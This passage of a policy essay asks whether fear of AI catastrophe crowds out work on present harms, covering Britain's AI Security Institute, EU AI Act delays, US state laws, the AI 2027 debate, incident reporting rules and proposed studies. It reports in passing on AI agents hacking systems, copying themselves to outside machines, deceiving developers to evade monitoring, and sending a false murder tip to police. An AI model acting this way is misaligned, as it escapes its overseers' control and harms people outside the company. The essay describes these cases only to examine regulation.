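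This is the clearest British case of an organisation dropping work on a near-term harm while continuing to work on catastrophic risk. The budget figures do not show what the institute had been spending on bias research, so the size of the loss is unknown. Not all of the freed capacity went to catastrophic risk. Kyle's examples of serious risks included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical and biological weapons. He turned to the danger that models might cause harm without human direction only near the end of the letter. The institute still studies how AI influences people's views and how society can become more resilient.

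Kyle said the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Politics is another possible explanation. The reference to freedom of speech addresses a complaint about AI safety that was common on the American right, and four months later the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. If ministers wanted to avoid that dispute, they would have had a reason to avoid work on bias even if nobody had feared extinction.

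Britain has done more to fund work on catastrophic AI risk than to legislate on it. In March 2025 the government was still promising legislation on the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That October, a peer asked whether the AI Security Institute would gain binding powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a reply that stressed the institute's research and left existing regulators to oversee most AI at the point of use. Meanwhile, DSIT addressed near-term harm by moving to outlaw AI apps that create fake nude images and to ensure that chatbots complied with online safety law.

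Regulators told Parliament that the law on AI discrimination was largely adequate, and the equality commission has legal powers but lacks money. The institute has money and experts but cannot stop a company from releasing a model. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's tests had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. A larger testing budget would not have given the institute the power to block them.

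The first large spending announcement after the alarms of September 2026 favoured security. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre for finding software flaws and £60 million for cyber defence. It also promised £10 million a year to study AI's effects on jobs and industry. If the institute's extra money covers four years, its budget will rise by £30 million a year, three times the sum for that research. Not all of the £415 million for security is for catastrophic risk, because hospitals and banks also need protection from ordinary hackers. The Treasury also presented the package as a way to support British companies and reduce dependence on foreign technology, which ministers would have wanted anyway.

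### Europe delays the rules for hiring and benefits

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 concentrated on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who gets benefits or assesses borrowers. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Governments and the European Parliament added such rules during negotiations, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test for and reduce dangers such as loss of control.

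The act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and benefits | August 2026 | December 2027 |
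| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the delays as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on technology. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. Protections for job applicants were originally due to take effect 12 months after the rules on systemic risk, and the new dates widen that gap to 28 months.

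Delays to Europe's technical standards offer a simpler explanation for this than displacement. Companies were supposed to use the standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the standards bodies were running late. For general-purpose models, experts convened by the Commission wrote a voluntary code of practice in under a year, so those rules could start without the standards. National governments must also set up authorities to police high-risk uses, and many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and one central office can start work sooner than 27 governments, whichever risks it handles.

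Industry lobbying also helps explain the delay, but not why the delay left out general-purpose models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause covering both those models and high-risk uses. They got most of what they wanted for high-risk uses, but not for general-purpose models. Perhaps officials thought the dangers of advanced models were too serious to postpone the rules on them. Rules that bind a few developers, most of them American, are also easier to keep than rules that bind every European employer that uses software to sort job applications.

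Even so, general-purpose models took up a good deal of the final negotiations in December 2023, and legislators might otherwise have used that time to make the high-risk rules simpler to apply. But they remained interested in near-term harm, and the 2026 agreement also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

### American states

Many American legislators took up near-term harms from AI just as the risk of extinction from AI became news. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, 440% more than the year before, and that 14 became law. Many of the new laws dealt with specific problems, such as faked videos in political advertising or the use of AI for profiling. In Congress, the number of AI bills rose from 88 to 181.

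Hatz and colleagues also surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023, around the time of the statement on extinction. Support for regulating AI rose significantly, especially among Republicans, and most officials expected more surveillance and misinformation. The rise is consistent with complementarity, but ChatGPT alone could explain it. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and more alarm would not have given them the staff or training they lacked.

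An early attempt to legislate on catastrophic risk failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on the largest AI models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that the bill ignored dangers from smaller, specialised models and might burden the state's companies. A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers and sets up incident reporting. The full requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

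New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators then agreed to cut these to $1 million and $3 million and to bring the act closer to California's.

Colorado, by contrast, narrowed its AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by software used in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations about its effect on business, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. In August 2025 he called them back for a special session, mainly to close a state budget shortfall. They failed to agree on changes to the act and postponed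 it to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review, and takes effect in January 2027.

Within about eight months, two large states passed laws on catastrophic risk and the most ambitious state law against AI discrimination, Colorado's, disappeared. But different legislatures made these decisions, and California's work on SB 53 took no time from Colorado's legislators. Colorado had no comparable catastrophic-risk law that could have competed with its discrimination law for attention. Its legislators were short of time because of the budget, and they faced determined opposition from business.

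The number of companies affected probably mattered more than talk of extinction, because a law that covers more companies draws more opposition and costs more to obey. SB 53 applies its fullest duties to a handful of rich developers, some of which already published plans like those it requires. Colorado's act would have covered banks, landlords, hospitals and employers, many of which had only bought the software.

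California is a better test because the same governor decided on each bill. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that it was too broad and overlapped with other rules. The same day, he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for children and for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York had adopted rules for such chatbots earlier that year.

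Protections against biased or unfair decisions therefore lost out in Colorado, Britain and the EU, but near-term protections as a whole did not, because measures on children, sexual images and fraud advanced. A simple contest between present harm and extinction risk does not easily explain this difference. Discrimination law had become politically divisive in the United States, and it imposes duties on a great many organisations, whereas few politicians want to defend an app that creates fake nudes.

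### Would Washington trade one protection for another?

Congress could create the competition that the state laws lack. For example, it could require safety tests for the most powerful models and, in exchange for industry's support, bar states from regulating AI in hiring. People worried about bias would then lose state protections so that people worried about catastrophe could gain safety tests.

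The main federal attempts to pre-empt (override) state laws have not offered this bargain. The ten-year ban that the Senate removed in July 2025 contained no new rules for frontier models. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that again left laws against discrimination the most exposed. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, singled out Colorado's, and asked officials to draft a national law that would override many state rules but spare those on child safety.

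The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have weakened laws on catastrophic risk more than laws on near-term harm. They would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do, but let them keep enforcing general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers. These proposals put the two camps on the same side. A bargain that pairs frontier testing with limits on state laws may become more tempting if Congress takes up the September 2026 calls for national rules, because the companies that support testing would also benefit from having fewer state laws to obey.

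### The enforcement actions of October 2026

Enforcers can act without new laws from Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it examine misleading promises about privacy or about control of dangerous agents.

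Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints concern delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide policy.

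A month of headlines about catastrophe evidently did not stop the attorneys general from suing over present harm. But lawyers need months to prepare a case like this, so they had probably committed their time before September. The FTC's investigation began in the summer too, so the company heads' calls for a slowdown did not cause it. If the alarm has drawn investigators away from ordinary harm, the effect should appear in the cases agencies open in 2027. Even then, fewer cases about biased lending could reflect the administration's dislike of discrimination claims, and fewer consumer cases overall could reflect a smaller budget.

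## Do the same reforms address both kinds of risk?

In April 2025 two widely read works made opposite forecasts about AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories. Members of both teams went to a workshop that July and looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years but found none. In November they published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

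### What both teams support

Despite their forecasts, the two teams agreed on these measures:

- research on alignment, together with controls that would still work if alignment failed;
- no autonomous control by today's AI over critical systems such as nuclear weapons;
- openness from leading developers about their safety measures;
- regular independent audits, during training as well as after it;
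- stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal protection for outside researchers;
- technical experts in government who can follow what the industry is doing;
- government vigilance for rapid progress that a company keeps secret.

They also agreed that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks.

The two groups still disagreed about how fast and how far AI will advance. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also think that controls other than alignment can do much to keep AI safe, while the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman unless somebody has solved alignment.

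The teams took no joint position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or on whether developers should need a licence. Their forecasts lead to different policies on these subjects.

Their agreement also covers less of the dispute over distraction than it seems to, because most of the measures apply to companies building the most advanced AI. For example, an audit of OpenAI's newest model would do little for a family whose benefits a much simpler program had cut off.

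### Resilience or restriction

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which the legal scholars they follow define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient society has many capable defenders and institutions, so it can absorb an attack or accident that nobody predicted. This approach can conflict with nonproliferation, which restricts who may hold powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models.

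Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. They also think it would do damage where it succeeded, because if only a few companies may build powerful AI, many products will run on the same model and share its flaws. If 1,000 hospitals rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can reach all of them, whereas a flaw in one of ten equally used models would expose only 100. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the danger to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

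Restriction can also weaken resilience by denying researchers outside the licensed companies the access they need to study how models fail. A government that relies on keeping a model secure may also neglect the defences it will need if somebody steals it. Against bioterrorism, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor would control access to dangerous materials, which helps whether the terrorist learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

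Most of the policies they group under resilience are "no regret", meaning that these would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they admit that releasing open models and encouraging competition could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these two policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It accepts that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail soon afterwards. It compares the problem to espionage. Good passwords will stop an ordinary criminal, but an intelligence service also has to make sure its own agents are not working for the enemy. Likewise, adding more AI systems to defend a network does not make anyone safer if those systems also have harmful aims.

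The group also doubts that spreading AI widely helps a government respond in a crisis. It asks whether, after a terrorist attack, a government would find it easier to tighten financial sanctions in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. A few large banks are indeed easier to command, but the failure of any one of them does more damage, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly worried about what happens when the government's order is wrong or comes too late.

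The two sides disagree less about open models than their slogans suggest. The AI Futures Project, which regards Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and knows of few if any safety groups that do. It expects companies' private models to become dangerous well before open ones, so it would restrict the private models first. Those restrictions might reduce both the risk of a takeover and the concentration of power.

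### The forecasts after 2026

In the joint article, both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years early. The *AI 2027* team had agreed to it "only barely", so the result counts more against Narayanan and Kapoor.

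They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity costs the giver money, though it is not quite acting against one's own interests.

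Their claim that the economy adopts AI slowly has held up better. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, so the case for restriction depends more on what AI can do inside these companies than on how quickly other businesses adopt it. The year's results therefore make it more likely that resilience would come too late. But restrictions could still be hard to enforce, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

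### Sorting the reforms

How a reform affects each concern often depends on how legislators write it.

| Reform | Which concern it serves | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in government | Both | Whether ordinary regulators can use them |
| Whistleblower protection | Both, or only one | Which workers and which dangers the law covers |
| Independent audits | Both, or only one | What the auditor has to check |
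| Incident reporting | Both, or only one | How bad an incident must be before it counts |
| Authority to halt a system | Both, or only one | Whether it reaches users of AI as well as developers |
| Licensing of developers | Mainly catastrophic risk, perhaps at the other's expense | How many companies can afford a licence |
| Limits on open weights | Mainly catastrophic risk, probably at the other's expense | Whether open models are dangerous enough to justify them |

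Technical staff are the most flexible of these, since someone who can test a model for dangerous agents can usually learn to test it for bias. But a shared team still has to choose what to do first. British MPs, for example, waited two months for a meeting with the AI Security Institute.

Whistleblower protection could have helped in different kinds of cases. The Australian officials who knew that Robodebt was unlawful and the OpenAI researcher who criticised his company's security both had warnings that their superiors did not want. A law that covers only AI developers would protect the researcher but not the officials. California's SB 53 is even narrower. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people it covers, and a California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors. Someone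 an agency hires to test a model or moderate its output may see both kinds of risk and have no protection under the law.

Legislators also dropped compulsory audits from the bill. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required yearly outside audits of developers from 2030. The law that passed only requires the largest developers to explain how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved in evaluating each new model. The dropped audits would have checked whether a company was following its own safety protocols, so they would have done little about bias unless the company had chosen to write protocols about it.

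A power to halt systems would address the dysfunction behind Robodebt, where the people who understood the error could not stop the scheme. If an independent official had suspended it after the tribunal ruling of March 2017, income averaging would have ended about 32 months sooner. The European Commission gained a similar power in August 2026, the power to order recalls of general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That might stop a dangerous model, but it would not prevent a ministry from using its own faulty software.

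Halting a system is also easier to justify when its users have an alternative. Recalling the only model used in 1,000 hospitals may endanger patients, so a regulator would be freer to act if the hospitals were resilient to losing it. Open weights make halting a system harder, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. This is a stronger argument for limiting open weights than the claim that only a few people should control dangerous technology.

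Limits on open weights would still do some harm now, because outside researchers could no longer examine the inner workings of such models for bias, and small companies would depend more on large ones. The effect of licensing is less clear. A licence could address both kinds of risk by requiring a company to test for discrimination as well as for loss of control. But if meeting its conditions cost $20 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion could easily pay, while a university or a start-up might not be able to afford it.

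### What California and Europe require companies to report

Almost everyone in the dispute supports incident reporting, which makes it a good test of whether one reform can address both kinds of risk. The European Union imposes separate reporting duties on makers of high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets benefits, and on makers of models that pose systemic risk.

| | California, SB 53 | EU, high-risk systems | EU, systemic-risk models |
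|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The system's provider, which can be a public authority | The model's developer |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The authority in the country where the incident occurred, or in some cases the AI Office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
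| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 15 days after becoming aware | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

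A developer must report an incident if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

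Only the last allows for a warning before anyone is hurt, and it requires both deception and a link to catastrophe. Suppose a model's errors cause five separate accidents that each do $300 million of damage but injure nobody. The damage totals $1.5 billion, but no single accident reaches the $1 billion threshold.

SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), even though that incident did more than any other event to revive fear of catastrophe. Judging by the law's definitions, this was probably because nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now considers its narrowness a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to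 strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

This gap matters for catastrophic risk as well as ordinary harm, because near misses can warn of later deaths, as they did in the mines that Moore and colleagues studied. A regulator that hears only about deaths misses this warning. The problem may also spread, because New York and Illinois have passed their own advanced AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

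Europe's incident-reporting rules for high-risk AI systems set no minimum number of victims. A violation of one person's fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, according to Olarte Moure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. An authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. In California, officials may pass reports to other agencies but need not, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will get a yearly anonymised summary, starting in January 2027.

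The systems also differ in what companies must report about causes. California's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for the chain of events, the corrective action and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A developer that has signed the code must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

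Finding out whether complacency contributed to an accident requires this sort of detail. American politicians have no right to it, so they have had to ask for it by letter. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic's first reply had not answered the question.

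### Would either scheme have caught Robodebt?

SB 53 would not have applied to Robodebt, because the scheme used no advanced model and a government department ran it. The government wrongly collected A$751 million, about A$2,000 a person on average, and even the total was well below the law's US$1 billion damage threshold. Losses spread across so many people can ruin families without being recognized as a catastrophe.

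Europe's rules were written for decisions about benefits, but the real Robodebt would probably have fallen outside them too. The act's definition of an AI system, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, requires the system to infer from its input how to produce an output. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed rule that officials had chosen. A law about AI can therefore miss an automated injustice because the software is too simple to count as AI.

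The delayed rules for high-risk systems would cover a version of Robodebt that used machine learning to find overpayments, but they don't take effect until December 2027. Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. If the department had built the system itself, it would be the provider and have to report on itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, it would have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, and the authority receiving the report would have seven days to take appropriate measures.

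The officials who misled the Ombudsman probably would not have sent such a report promptly. They might have argued that no violation had occurred because the method was lawful. The 2017 tribunal ruling would have made this argument harder to defend, and a rights body that learned of the ruling could have asked why it had received no report. Claimants and staff need their own way to reach the regulator when an organisation is unwilling to admit mistakes, because a duty to report works less well there.

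### Would either have caught the Philadelphia tip?

The false murder tip would not have qualified in California, because nobody was injured and the model deceived the police, not its developer. It is also unclear whether Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, passes the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

Europe's rules would probably not have applied either, even if the model had written to the police in Lyon. The website marked the tip as spam, so it led to none of the serious harms that trigger a report. If detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, Anthropic might have had to report a violation of that person's rights. The company's failure would have been the same in both cases, and the only difference would have been whether the spam filter stopped the tip.

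The reporting deadlines would not have helped much, because the 15 days allowed in California and Europe start when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, so a report to a regulator at the same speed would have been on time, even though the tip had gone unread for ten weeks.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes the same criticism of reporting duties in general, and describes how expensive it can be for a company to find out what its models have done. Under such rules, a company that searches its logs carefully takes on more duties than one that does not look. To remove the advantage of not looking, a law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting. If Anthropic had been required to review its test logs within 30 days, it would have found the tip at least six weeks sooner.

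OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. That would cover the Hugging Face incident, whether or not anybody was hurt. But it would not cover the tip, because the police form was open to anyone and the model had no security controls to get around. A broader rule could cover any unauthorised action that affects people outside the company.

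Broader rules produce more reports, which someone has to read. Suppose a regulator has five analysts who can each examine ten reports a week, 50 weeks a year, for a total of 2,500. If the rule brought in 50,000 reports a year, 95% would go unread, perhaps including one about an agent that had copied itself onto outside machines. The regulator would have the same problem Anthropic had with its logs.

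A two-level reporting scheme could avoid some of this. Companies would send brief standard entries about minor failures, which a computer could search for patterns, and full reports explaining the causes of any failure that could have done serious harm, even if it did none. The false tip would need at least a brief entry, and the Hugging Face incident would need a full report. But the line between the levels would need regular revision, or companies might overlook new kinds of near miss, as Madsen's airlines did.

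## What evidence could settle the question

Stricter reporting rules would show how often AI systems fail, but not whether fear of catastrophe led anyone to neglect those failures. To find that out, researchers would have to estimate what the public, editors, donors and officials would have done without the fear. Researchers have managed this in similar disputes. For example, people used to argue without evidence about whether small, cheap policies reduce support for expensive ones, until three researchers ran the experiments described in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*.

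### What each view predicts

| Level | What to measure | If the concerns compete | If they are independent | If they support each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal concern | How people divide money between causes after weeks of reading about catastrophe | They give less to present harm and weak institutions than a comparison group does | They give the same | They give more |
| News | Stories about bias, fraud or failing regulators | Outlets that cover catastrophe heavily run fewer of them than similar outlets do | They run as many | They run more |
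| Research and funding | Grants, and the jobs that researchers leave | Other projects lose money or staff that nobody replaces | They lose nothing | They gain money or staff |
| Law and state capacity | Cases opened, inspectors' hours, laws passed | Agencies under pressure to deal with catastrophe do less other work than similar agencies | They do as much | They do more |

Different evidence would count against competition at each level. Readers might give more to preventing catastrophe but take all of it from causes unrelated to AI, such as flood defence. Outlets that wrote most about rogue agents might also write more than their rivals about wrongful debts. New safety researchers might all come from jobs in advertising. Agencies required to test advanced models might open as many lending cases as before. The opposite results would count against complementarity.

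Independence is harder to establish, because a small study may be too imprecise to detect an effect. An estimated range of −0.1 to 0.3 for the displacement rate would be consistent with all three views. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 would count against independence and complementarity, while a range of −0.02 to 0.03 would suggest that any effect in either direction is too small to matter much.

A surge of interest in AI can raise both concerns together and hide any displacement of one by the other. This is the main threat to all such research, and it made the 2023 search data hard to interpret. But adjusting for general interest in AI can cause the opposite mistake. If warnings about extinction made people interested in AI, and editors responded by commissioning articles about bias, the adjustment would remove a real benefit of the warnings from the estimate. It is safer to compare people or organisations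 that went through the same surge but heard different amounts about catastrophe.

### An experiment with a fixed budget

The experiments on cheap and expensive policies are a good model because people had to make decisions, not just rate problems. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing. Others could introduce the tax, a "nudge", both or neither. The nudge would sign households up for renewable energy unless they opted out.

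In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when the nudge was also available. People could choose both, so a limited budget does not explain the drop. In another experiment, only a nudge aimed at the same problem as the tax reduced support for it. Support fell from 45% to 26% when people could also choose the green energy nudge, but was 44% when the nudge concerned retirement savings.

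The researchers also tested 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had influenced policy in their jobs. Of those who considered the carbon tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. In a final experiment, support for the tax recovered from 60% to 72% when people learned how little the nudge would achieve, apparently because they had hoped the cheaper policy would make the expensive one unnecessary.

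Fear of catastrophe could weaken support for rules on hiring software in the same way, without using up anybody's worry. If companies agree to let outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, voters may feel that somebody has dealt with AI. An experiment on distraction should therefore test policies as well as warnings. It could run as follows:

1. Recruit 4,000 members of the public, and separately several hundred officials from regulators and local councils.
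2. Ask each member of the public to divide $100 between preventing AI catastrophe, correcting biased decisions, hiring staff for regulators, and causes unrelated to AI. To make the choice real, donate the money as some of them, chosen at random, have asked. Officials divide 100 hours of staff time instead.
3. Assign people at random to read two articles a week for eight weeks. One group reads about catastrophe, another about present harm, and another about new AI products with no mention of danger. In half of each group, the articles also report that companies have agreed to outside safety tests.
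4. Repeat the division after one week, after eight weeks and three months after the reading ends.

The group that reads about AI products matters most because its reading keeps up interest in AI without adding fear. Suppose this group gives $10 to preventing catastrophe, $15 to correcting bias, $5 to regulators and $70 to other causes, while the group that reads about catastrophe gives $19, $13, $4 and $64 to the same causes. The second group gives $9 more to preventing catastrophe and $3 less to bias and regulators combined, so the displacement rate is 3/9, or about 0.33.

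With a fixed total, some loss is unavoidable. If the $9 had come proportionally from everything else, bias and regulators would have lost $2, since they received $20 of the other $90. A loss of $3 suggests that people see catastrophe and present AI harm as substitutes, while a loss of $1 would suggest that they see them as related and protect one when they become worried about the other.

The biggest difficulty is that participants also follow the news. If the comparison group reads about new products in the experiment but hears about rogue agents every day outside it, the group will not stay calm, and the experiment will underestimate any effect. People may also drop out because they are tired of reading about death, which would leave an unusually calm group. Finally, an official who assigns 20 hypothetical hours to testing for bias may not do the same at work.

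Researchers could get some of this evidence from existing data with little effort. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines only once, but in two of their studies they also asked participants to rank AI's possible effects, and their data and code are public. Anyone could check whether participants who read about extinction ranked present harm lower than those who read about present harm.

### Before and after September 2026

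Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement*, studied how fraud cases in the United States changed after the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) turned to counterterrorism following the attacks of 11 September 2001. Local FBI offices that moved more of their effort from white-collar crime to terrorism had larger drops in the white-collar cases they sent to prosecutors, and their areas had larger increases in wire fraud, insider trading and fraud within financial institutions. Nguyen used differences in the size of local Muslim populations to help separate the effect of the new priority from other changes.

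GAO's *FBI Transformation* (August 2004) addressed a similar question with less time and data. It called the data inconclusive on how the FBI's shift to counterterrorism had affected ordinary crime enforcement. Researchers may likewise need several years of data on AI, and a comparison between offices, before they find anything conclusive.

The company heads' calls for a slowdown give researchers a precise date, Saturday 12 September 2026. They could study it in these steps:

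1. Choose about 100 consumer, civil rights and data protection agencies in American states and other countries.
2. Score each one on how likely alarm about catastrophe was to change its work, using only facts from before September 2026. An agency would score highly if it enforced a law on advanced models or had engineers whom it could move to testing them.
3. Count the cases about biased lending, wrongful benefit decisions and fraud that each agency opened every month from September 2024 to September 2028. Count cases unrelated to AI as well.
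4. Check that agencies with high and low scores followed similar trends before September 2026, and then compare how much they changed.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences study. Suppose both groups opened an average of 40 AI cases a month before the calls. Afterwards, the high-scoring agencies open 50 and the others open 56. Both open more cases because complaints about AI are growing everywhere. But the high-scoring agencies gained 10 cases a month while the others gained 16, so alarm about catastrophe may have kept the high-scoring agencies from opening another six a month.

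Because the calls reached agencies everywhere, the comparison can measure only the extra drop in casework at the agencies that alarm affected most. If every agency handled four fewer cases a month because its director spent the autumn in meetings about superintelligence, the comparison would not detect the drop.

Other events around the date also make any effect harder to isolate. Jacob Coxon had resigned a few days earlier, and President Trump was blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, as The Times of Israel reported. Agencies run by the president's allies might ignore catastrophic risk because of his view, and might also have less interest in bias. Researchers could partly address this by comparing agencies under the same party. They could also repeat the study with an earlier, false date, which should show no effect.

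### Following the money and the people

Official budgets can miss much of a shift in priorities. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), the FBI formally moved 1,143 field agents' posts away from drugs, fraud and other traditional crime between 2000 and 2004. Time records showed that the number of agents actually working on such crime fell by 2,190, nearly twice the planned number, because headquarters had told local offices to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed.

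The inspectors also found that the number of agents on bank fraud cases worth less than $100,000 fell from 111 to 20, while corporate fraud, the FBI's top financial priority, got more agents. An AI regulator under pressure might similarly keep its famous case against a large company and drop hundreds of small complaints about benefits.

Then the inspectors asked whether anyone else had taken over the work. In a survey of state and local police, only 9% reported that the FBI's shift had harmed their own work on white-collar crime. But prosecutors' records showed that other agencies had not made up for most of the missing bank fraud cases. The survey was a poor guide to the harm to victims, because a police force that never investigated bank fraud is unaffected when the FBI stops investigating it.

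A similar study of AI could start with a known increase in work on catastrophe, such as Britain's extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The companies' new outside evaluators would be another good subject. Anthropic has committed to giving them offices, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI has said it will follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Somebody has to fill those offices. The study would have four steps:

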